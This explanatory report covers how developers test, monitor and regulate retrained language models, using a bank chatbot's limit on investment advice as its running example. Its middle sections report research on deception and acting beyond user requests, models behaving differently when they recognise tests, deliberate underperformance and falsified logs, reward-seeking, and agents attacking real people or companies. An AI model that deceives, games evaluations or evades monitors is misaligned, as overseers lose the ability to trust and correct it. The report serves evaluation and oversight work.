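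The limit on refusals needs its own test. For example, if a model answers 149 ordinary questions without a refusal, we can say with 95% confidence that its refusal rate is at most 2%. Requiring a candidate to pass both tests doesn't weaken either, because a model that breaks one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test. Testing a separate 0.5% limit for pension transfers would require another 598 clean answers on that subject.

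### Ten candidates and one lucky pass

The search for a good weight tends to produce many candidates. If ten candidates all just exceed the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The bank could require stronger evidence from each candidate. Limiting each one to a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly would keep the total chance of a wrong pass under 5%, but each would need 1,058 clean answers instead of 598. Choosing among the candidates on one set of questions and testing only the winner on another would usually require fewer answers.

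Reusing the test questions causes a different problem. If engineers read the failures and adjust the weights to fix them, those questions become part of the training process. The next candidate may pass only because it handles those particular questions well, and the bank would need new questions to test whether it follows the limit on others.

The 95% is also how often the test catches a bad model. The share of passing models that are good depends on how many good candidates are tested, so careful training matters even with a sound test. Suppose that over several years the bank tests 90 candidates that just exceed the limit and ten with a true rate of 0.1%. About 4.5 of the bad ones and 5.5 of the good ones would pass the test with 598 questions, so nearly half of the released models would break the limit.

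### Training with the final test in view

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined constrained training with a final test of this kind. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and its separate models for reward and cost:

1. Split the available requests into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate on the first set, using a multiplier to enforce a limit that is deliberately stricter than the real one.
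3. Have the candidate answer the requests in the test set, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the real limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With $\bar{C}$ for the average cost, $S$ for the standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ for the limit and $m$ for the number of test requests, the two conditions are

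$$\bar{C} + K S \le \tau \;\;\text{(training)} \qquad\qquad \bar{C} + \frac{t}{\sqrt{m}}\, S \le \tau \;\;\text{(test)}$$

The number $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. Suppose the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 3 and the average cost on the test set is −0.10. With 4,000 test requests, the upper bound is about −0.04 and the candidate passes. With 400 requests and the same average, the bound is about +0.09 and the candidate fails.

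Training needs the stricter limit because a model will look better on the requests it was trained on than on new ones. Chittepu and colleagues treat this as a multiple-comparisons problem, like the ten lucky candidates. They make $K$ larger than the test requires by adding two terms, one based on the size of each training batch and the other on the size of the test set. With their settings and a batch of 64 answers, $K$ is about 0.69. In the example, the training target would then be an average cost of about −2.1, far below what the test requires.

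The overall design comes from the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues (2019). Such an algorithm takes data $D$, a measure $g$ that is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. It must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\text{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns. Returning no model counts as acceptable. This is what makes the guarantee possible, because with too little data the algorithm can decline to return anything.

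Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with the smallest model, each using 1,000 resampled training examples and allowing a 10% failure rate. None returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 9.5%, just below the allowed 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment tested the strict training limit but did not show whether the safety test would reject a bad model.

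They then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the strictest two, −9 and −12. They ran each comparison only once. On 100 new requests, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, 55 to 30, which is surprising because it trains under a stricter limit.

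The guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, on requests like those in the test. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model's scores. Because the guarantee is about an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users phrase requests differently or if harmful requests become more common.

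Their proof also assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples of graded scores but can be badly wrong for rare violations. If the bank scored each answer 0 or 1 and tested only 50, it would probably see no violations. The standard deviation and the t-test's upper bound would then both be zero, so the candidate would pass on almost no evidence. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution, but the bank would need almost 60,000 answers without a violation to use it, compared with 598 for the exact calculation for counted violations.

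"No Solution Found" is also less safe for a deployed model than the theory assumes. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer may return to a base model. The bank's fallback is the current chatbot, which gives advice on 4% of investment questions, so rejecting a candidate with an upper bound of 0.9% would leave customers with a much worse chatbot. Filtering or switching off investment questions while the bank tries again would be better than relaxing the test.

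### Finding what the update broke

A candidate can meet both limits and still produce negative flips. Yan and colleagues introduced the standard measure of them in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), on classifiers. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{old model right on } i,\ \text{new model wrong on } i\}$$

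Later researchers have used other denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of its errors that the update caused.

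Suppose the old chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 banking questions correctly and the new one answers 910 correctly. The new chatbot fixes 50 of the old one's mistakes but makes 40 new ones, which the one-point rise in accuracy doesn't show. The negative flip rate is 4% of all questions, or 4.4% of those the old chatbot got right. The update caused 40 of the new chatbot's 90 errors, or 44%.

An updated language model can get many answers wrong that the old model got right, even when its average score barely changes. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates of these "negative flips" above 60% for some combinations of update and task, with more flips when the overall improvement was small. The highest figures should be read with some caution, because on summarisation tasks even a slight drop in a continuous score could count as a flip. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, replacing Llama 1 with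 Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but about 10% of the answers went from right to wrong. Training a small add-on for compatibility with the old model cut those flips by about 40%, but the same method slightly increased flips between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2.

Testing both versions on the same questions makes it easier to tell a real change from chance, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The comparison then depends only on the flips:

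| Mistakes fixed | New mistakes | Change in accuracy | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | +1 point | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | +1 point | 34% |

With 15 fixes and 5 new mistakes, the bank has fairly good evidence that the new chatbot is more accurate. Getting 50 fixes and 40 new mistakes would raise accuracy by the same amount but wouldn't be fairly good evidence of improvement. If the bank had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 questions, a gap of at least one point would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

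A chatbot that samples its answers can also give different answers to the same question without having been retrained. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will show a negative flip, a right answer followed by a wrong one, 9% of the time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* avoids this by making answers reproducible. A bank that wants to test with realistic sampling can run the old chatbot twice and subtract the number of negative flips between those runs from the number between the old and new versions.

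The same paper tested whether signals available when a model answers could predict which answers will get worse, and found none that works everywhere. For now, a developer has to rerun the questions and compare the answers.

The limit can also be on the flip rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues treated model updating as a constrained problem, with negative flips capped at zero or a small constant, and then relaxed it into joint training with a term that ties the new model to the old one. The paper's own method teaches a model that handles images and text to decline questions it can't answer, while capping the number of correct answers it loses. It uses held-out images to set the threshold for declining. The bank has a similar aim. If it capped negative flips at 1% of ordinary questions, it would need to test a candidate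 on 299 ordinary questions without a negative flip to show that the candidate complied.

### Replaying real conversations

Each of these tests checks for faults that someone has already thought of, but retraining can introduce others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that looks for both known and new faults. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the deployed model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions count the known kinds. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast from the simulated conversations.

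Researchers applied this forecasting method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results from real use, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

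OpenAI's usual tests use difficult requests that have caused failures before. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replayed conversations did so 92% of the time, and 84% of the time across all categories with a change that large.

Forecasting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 0.4% for the bank's chatbot could mean a true rate of 0.6%, and half of the errors were larger. For GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change was about as accurate on average as replaying conversations. Replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories where rates changed a lot. That comparison is more relevant to a bank that wants to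 cut violations to an eighth.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and found that most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank should therefore test its candidate in a copy of the full product, with the same prompts and account tools.

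An audit of replayed conversations performed better on the same fault, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which Williams and colleagues identified in retrospect.

They also found that rates of misbehaviour drifted while a single model was in use. The rates typically varied more within one deployment than from one version to the next, though updates to system prompts may explain some of the drift. If the bank compared the old chatbot's violations in March with the new one's in April, it could easily mistake a change in customers' questions for an effect of retraining. Running both versions on the same questions avoids this.

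OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A 0.5% limit is well above that rate, but finding a disastrous answer rarer than that would need a targeted search. The graders also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss deception that doesn't appear in that reasoning.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and 63.9% of the time correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. The average error in the forecast rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For models that use software tools, OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools' responses so that an untested candidate can't damage live systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such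 a forecast, based on employees' coding sessions.

A replayed conversation still contains the old model's earlier answers and stops after one new answer, so it misses what happens next. For example, a customer who receives a polite refusal may rephrase the question until the chatbot answers. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but a model that refuses much more often than its predecessor might change customers' behaviour more.

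A small trial with real users can reveal this. The bank could randomly assign 2% of customers to the candidate and have reviewers judge the answers, because customers may rate faulty answers highly, as they probably did in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o. The trial should come after the held-out test, because even a candidate exactly at the limit would give customers forbidden advice in about 50 of every 10,000 answers to investment questions.

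### A candidate that OpenAI withheld

Developers rarely announce that a candidate has failed, but on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

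These accounts don't give scores, the number of test cases or a numerical passing threshold. They suggest that the comparison with the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was important, but they don't show whether a model that only matched it would have passed. This matters because GPT-6 Astra had problems too. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Because a faulty predecessor is a poor standard, the bank also needs its fixed 0.5%.

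Jackson, a journalist, thought the decision was probably right but objected that OpenAI alone had made it. OpenAI told reporters that it would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings. With each new attempt from that base, a flawed model has another chance to pass by luck and engineers know more about what the tests check, so new test cases matter more after a failure.

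The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, and an outside test of it shows how a retest can work. SecureBio, an independent group, tested the model for the risk of biological misuse and published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26 and reported four days later that an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were turned off. OpenAI supplied updated variants on November 6, and the model refused every request on that test with the filters still off. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

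SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one model checkpoint (the same saved parameters) with different safeguard settings, so the repair may not have involved retraining. By the second test, OpenAI also knew which kind of request had got through. A perfect score on new requests of that kind would have been stronger evidence than a perfect score on the same test.

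## Why might a model that passed its tests break the limit in use?

Suppose the bank's candidate answers 598 investment questions without giving personal advice, and the bank releases it. Three months later, reviewers find advice in 1.2% of its answers to customers. A chatbot that gave advice at that rate would pass the test less than one time in a thousand, so the candidate probably didn't pass by luck. It is more likely that customers ask different questions from those in the test, the chatbot behaved differently because it recognised the test, training taught it to disguise its advice, or a later update changed its parameters.

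### Requests that the test did not contain

A violation rate is an average over many kinds of request. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the test and $q_k$ of real use, and the chatbot breaks the limit on a share $v_k$ of such requests, then

$$v_{\text{test}} = \sum_k p_k v_k, \qquad v_{\text{use}} = \sum_k q_k v_k$$

Suppose the chatbot gives advice on 0.2% of direct questions about investments, but on 5% of those that come up late in a long conversation about something else, such as a divorce. If late questions make up 5% of the test, the chatbot gives advice on 0.44% of all test questions. If they make up 20% of real use, the rate rises to 1.16%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

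If no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the test, the model breaks the limit at most $c$ times as often in use as in the test. Here $c$ is 4, which allows a rate of up to 1.76% in use. This bound doesn't hold if the test leaves out a kind of request that occurs in use. If the bank tested only in English, but 3% of questions in use were in Polish and the chatbot gave advice on a fifth of those, the Polish questions would add 0.6 percentage points to the rate.

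Customers can make the shift worse by rephrasing refused questions, because the requests on which the chatbot is weakest become more common after release.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from OpenAI's replayed conversations. Changes in what users asked mattered less than flaws in the test environment, but even without those flaws, the errors were large enough that a forecast of 0.4% could mean an actual rate of 1%. Williams and colleagues also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, so their forecasts may not hold in those cases. A bank that excluded attachments from its tests would likewise not learn how its model responds when customers upload a pension statement and ask what to do with it.

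When the mix of requests changes, the bank can correct its old test results with importance weights, the same ratios $q_k/p_k$ that it could use in training. Late questions get a weight of 4 and direct ones a weight of 0.84. The correction costs precision, since the equivalent number of equally weighted questions is only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which reduces a test of 1,260 questions to about 855. A safer approach is to require every important kind of request to meet the 0.5% limit separately, since no mix of them can then exceed it.

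### Models that recognise a test

Test requests often look artificial. They may involve invented people with no history, or software tools that return inconsistent results. A model that detects these signs may tailor its answer to what the evaluators seem to want.

A model may break a limit less often when it recognises that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. On tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more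 often that they were being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

Models can develop this awareness without any training on safety tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks it through an earlier stage of o3's reinforcement learning, which aimed only to improve the model's abilities. During that stage, the share of safety-test samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

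By late 2026, such reasoning was common in some of the strongest models. In 96% of runs in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not conclude that it is being evaluated, and even if it does, it may not act on that conclusion.

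Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 relates more directly to the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that awareness might be more common than the company believed.

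OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI reported in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But according to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

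A short calculation shows how awareness weakens a test. If the chatbot recognises a share $a$ of the test questions as a test, then

$$v_{\text{test}} = a\,v_{\text{aware}} + (1 - a)\,v_{\text{unaware}}, \qquad \text{so} \quad v_{\text{unaware}} \le \frac{v_{\text{test}}}{1 - a}$$

If the chatbot's true test rate is 0.2% and it recognises half of the questions, its rate on the unrecognised ones is at most 0.4%. If it recognises 96% of the questions, that rate could be as high as 5%, worse than the old chatbot's 4%. It could also be 0.2% or lower, and the test contains too few unrecognised questions to tell.

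Models can also do worse in tests than in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, on long tasks where the model came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

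An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict this. In it, peralice added one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line stated the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The experiment took a couple of days and used one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

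A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently justified such attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The bank's chatbot would likewise break its limit if it recommended a fund to a customer it believed was invented.

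The bank's best protection is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, and far more often in conventional tests. The bank can also measure how much awareness of being tested affects the model by running the same questions with and without a line stating what the test measures. If the violation rate hardly changes, awareness may have little effect, or the model may have recognised the test without the line.

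### Faults that training has hidden

Training rewards behaviour that the judge can see. A chatbot can therefore improve its score by no longer giving advice, or by avoiding the phrases that the judge recognises as advice. Google's misplaced penalty had the second kind of effect. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often, but it took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

OpenAI can't yet explain one case, in which it compared a late version of o3 from before safety training with the released model on several tests of misconduct. In the log test, the model was under pressure to falsify records. In the question test, the model would not be deployed if it scored well, and the misconduct was scoring badly on purpose.

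| Test | Reasoning about oversight or rewards, before | Released model | Misconduct, before | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the log test, both the misconduct and the reasoning about oversight almost disappeared. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about being watched. The other test shows that later training doesn't reliably remove either the misconduct or the reasoning about oversight.

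Developers try to tell these possibilities apart by looking inside the model. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal signals, like the one Chen and colleagues used on harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes. If the bank built a probe to detect when the model steers a customer towards a fund, the probe might detect "many people in your position choose this fund" as easily as "I recommend this fund", as long as the two produce similar internal signals.

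Another approach is to run the old and retrained models on the same requests and compare their internal signals. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-2 before and after training against toxic language. The parts of the model that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. This explains why the old behaviour could return. A similar result for the bank's chatbot wouldn't itself be a violation, since the chatbot is allowed to contain information about which funds have done well. But the retraining might then be easier to undo than the bank would expect from the test score.

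Neither kind of check is reliable enough to replace a behavioural test. A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the word "fund". A comparison of versions can find differences that don't exist. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a standard tool for such comparisons sometimes labelled concepts as new in the retrained model when both versions had them. OpenAI also warns that a model may learn to evade a probe used as a training signal, so the bank should keep any probe it relies on out of training.

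Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, leave the internal signals alone and test why a model behaves well. They fine-tune two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain behaviour while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. They then measure how often each copy shows the behaviour:

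$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, authority against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, authority for})$$

A model that ignores graders has a gap of about zero, and one that follows its authority has a negative gap. A large positive gap means the model does what it believes will be rewarded. If the bank's copies gave advice on 6% or 0.3% of questions, depending on what they had learned about graders, the gap would be 5.7 percentage points. The chatbot's good behaviour would then depend largely on its belief about how it is graded.

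In versions of o3 from before its safety training, the gap for harmless choices of programming style grew during reinforcement learning. Honesty followed a similar pattern in a test where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model had learned about graders affected whether it kept the promise far more in a late version than in an early one. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded.

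The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they already had evidence about. A model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flawed grading had a gap of 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second such model showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to exploit grading less thoroughly. This is better validation than most internal checks have, but the study did not measure the released o3 or any newer OpenAI flagship model.

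### Later training that weakens the limit

The bank will probably train its chatbot again, perhaps to explain a new savings account. Unless that training includes the limit on advice, the loss won't penalize updates that undo the limit. The chatbot's restraint may also be fragile if it depends mainly on the first few words of an answer.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed much of a model's safety training. Ordinary, harmless instruction data also weakened it, though less. After fine-tuning on one such harmless dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16%. These models are old, and the test requests were openly harmful, so the bank can't assume the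 effect would be the same size in its own model.

One explanation, proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is that further fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned in alignment much more than what it learned in pre-training, because alignment uses far less data. In their experiments, aligned models trained on contrary examples moved quickly back towards their pre-trained behaviour, then changed more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. Much of the pre-training text about investing consists of people making recommendations, so a bank's chatbot might drift back towards making them too.

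The problem persists in more recent models such as Qwen-3.5, which Entesari and Fazlyab used to test fine-tuning under a chance constraint. Their test was severe because they trained the model for 20 passes over data that was half harmful. A bank's product data would probably do less damage in one update, but the model may go through many updates.

Small changes can add up without being noticed. Suppose each update multiplies the rate of advice by 1.3, starting from 0.3%:

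| Updates since the limit was tested | Violation rate | Expected violations in 1,260 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.39% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.51% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.66% | 8.3 |

Comparing each version with the previous one would not reliably detect a rise from 3.8 expected violations to 4.9, yet the chatbot exceeds the limit after two updates. The bank should therefore test every version against the fixed 0.5% limit and keep examples of compliant answers, or the limit itself, in every later training run. It also needs to check the data it reuses, because that data can bring a habit back, as happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5. A company that retrains as often as Cursor does would have to automate most of this.

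### Monitoring after release

No test before release rules out all of these failures, so the bank has to keep measuring after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for misconduct, each with its own blind spots. When Williams and colleagues rerun their graders on real traffic, they check whether any new fault has appeared, whether known faults became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

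The bank should estimate how often its chatbot breaks the limit from a random sample of real answers to investment questions, judged by the definition it used before release. Complaints can reveal new kinds of failure but not how often failures occur, because customers rarely complain about a recommendation they welcome. Automated monitors can screen more answers than people can, but they may become less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make advanced models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. They are mainly concerned with agents that carry out long tasks. A bank that can read every word its chatbot sends to customers is in a better position, as long as people judge some of the answers that the monitor passes.

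An alarm threshold has to balance false alarms against missed failures. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen answers a week. If the chatbot's true rate is 0.2%, they will find about two violations in an average week. These are the chances of an alarm under two possible rules:

| True violation rate | 8 or more violations in one week | 17 or more in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
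| 0.5% | 13% | 78% |
| 1% | 78% | over 99% |
| 2% | over 99% | over 99% |

The weekly rule catches a sudden failure quickly, and the four-week rule catches a slow drift that the weekly one would usually miss. Setting the weekly threshold at five would give earlier warnings, but a chatbot with a true rate of 0.2% would set off an alarm in about 5% of weeks, which is two or three times a year.

When an alarm goes off, the bank should investigate. It can rerun the released chatbot on its original test questions and run the previous version on the new ones. If the released chatbot still does well on the original questions but both versions do badly on the new ones, customers' questions have probably changed. If the released chatbot does worse on the original questions than it once did, its parameters, prompt or tools have probably changed.

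The bank should write down its conditions for withdrawing a version before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. One sensible condition would be ten or more violations in a random sample of 1,000, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce that many only about 3% of the time. Another might be a single answer that could cost a customer their savings, whatever the overall violation rate. The bank also has to decide what will replace a withdrawn version. Its staff could answer investment questions until another version passes the test, which would be safer than bringing back the original chatbot.

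## What do regulators require when a deployed model is retrained?

When a deployed model breaks a limit, the developer needs to know whether the law requires retraining and whether someone must assess the retrained version before customers use it. None of the rules below specifies which weights to use in retraining, and only China's mentions further training as a remedy.

### When a developer has to correct a model

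China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must act promptly, for instance by stopping its generation and removing it. The provider must also make corrections through "measures such as model optimization training" and report to the authorities. Optimization training means further training, so it would include reweighting.

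The words "such as" in Article 14 allow other corrections. It also sets no violation rate and no deadline beyond "promptly". The April 2023 draft was stricter, since it gave providers three months to prevent the model from generating the content again. Taken literally, this required the model to comply on every request, which training alone normally can't guarantee.

Illegal content includes incitement to subversion or ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Where no other statute sets the penalty, regulators can warn a provider or order a correction within a set period. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

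The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention retraining as a remedy, but the European Commission can demand a result that may require it. Its powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on August 2, 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists four of them:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
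| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Demand compliance or risk reduction, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A provider told to reduce a risk could retrain the model, add a filter or remove a feature. Before using Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission may make these commitments binding, and in principle they could include a violation rate.

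The Commission started using these powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

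In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU AI Act covered this. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned both companies about safety incidents. These accounts report requests and questions, but no orders to change a model.

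These powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models. If the bank built its chatbot on another company's model, the powers would give the bank no new duties, but a recall of that model could leave it without a chatbot.

### A retraining plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules for retraining a deployed model. Makers of medical devices often need a new marketing application when they change a device significantly. This process suits a scanner better than software that is retrained every few months. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

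The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The method, called the modification protocol, covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. It also sets the pass marks before anyone sees the results. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

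The FDA gave an example in the 2019 discussion paper that first proposed such plans. Software in an intensive care unit reads patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they start to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. In today's three parts, its plan might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Reduce false alarms while detecting at least as many unstable patients |
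| Protocol | Collect and label new patient data, retrain, and compare the new version with the old one |
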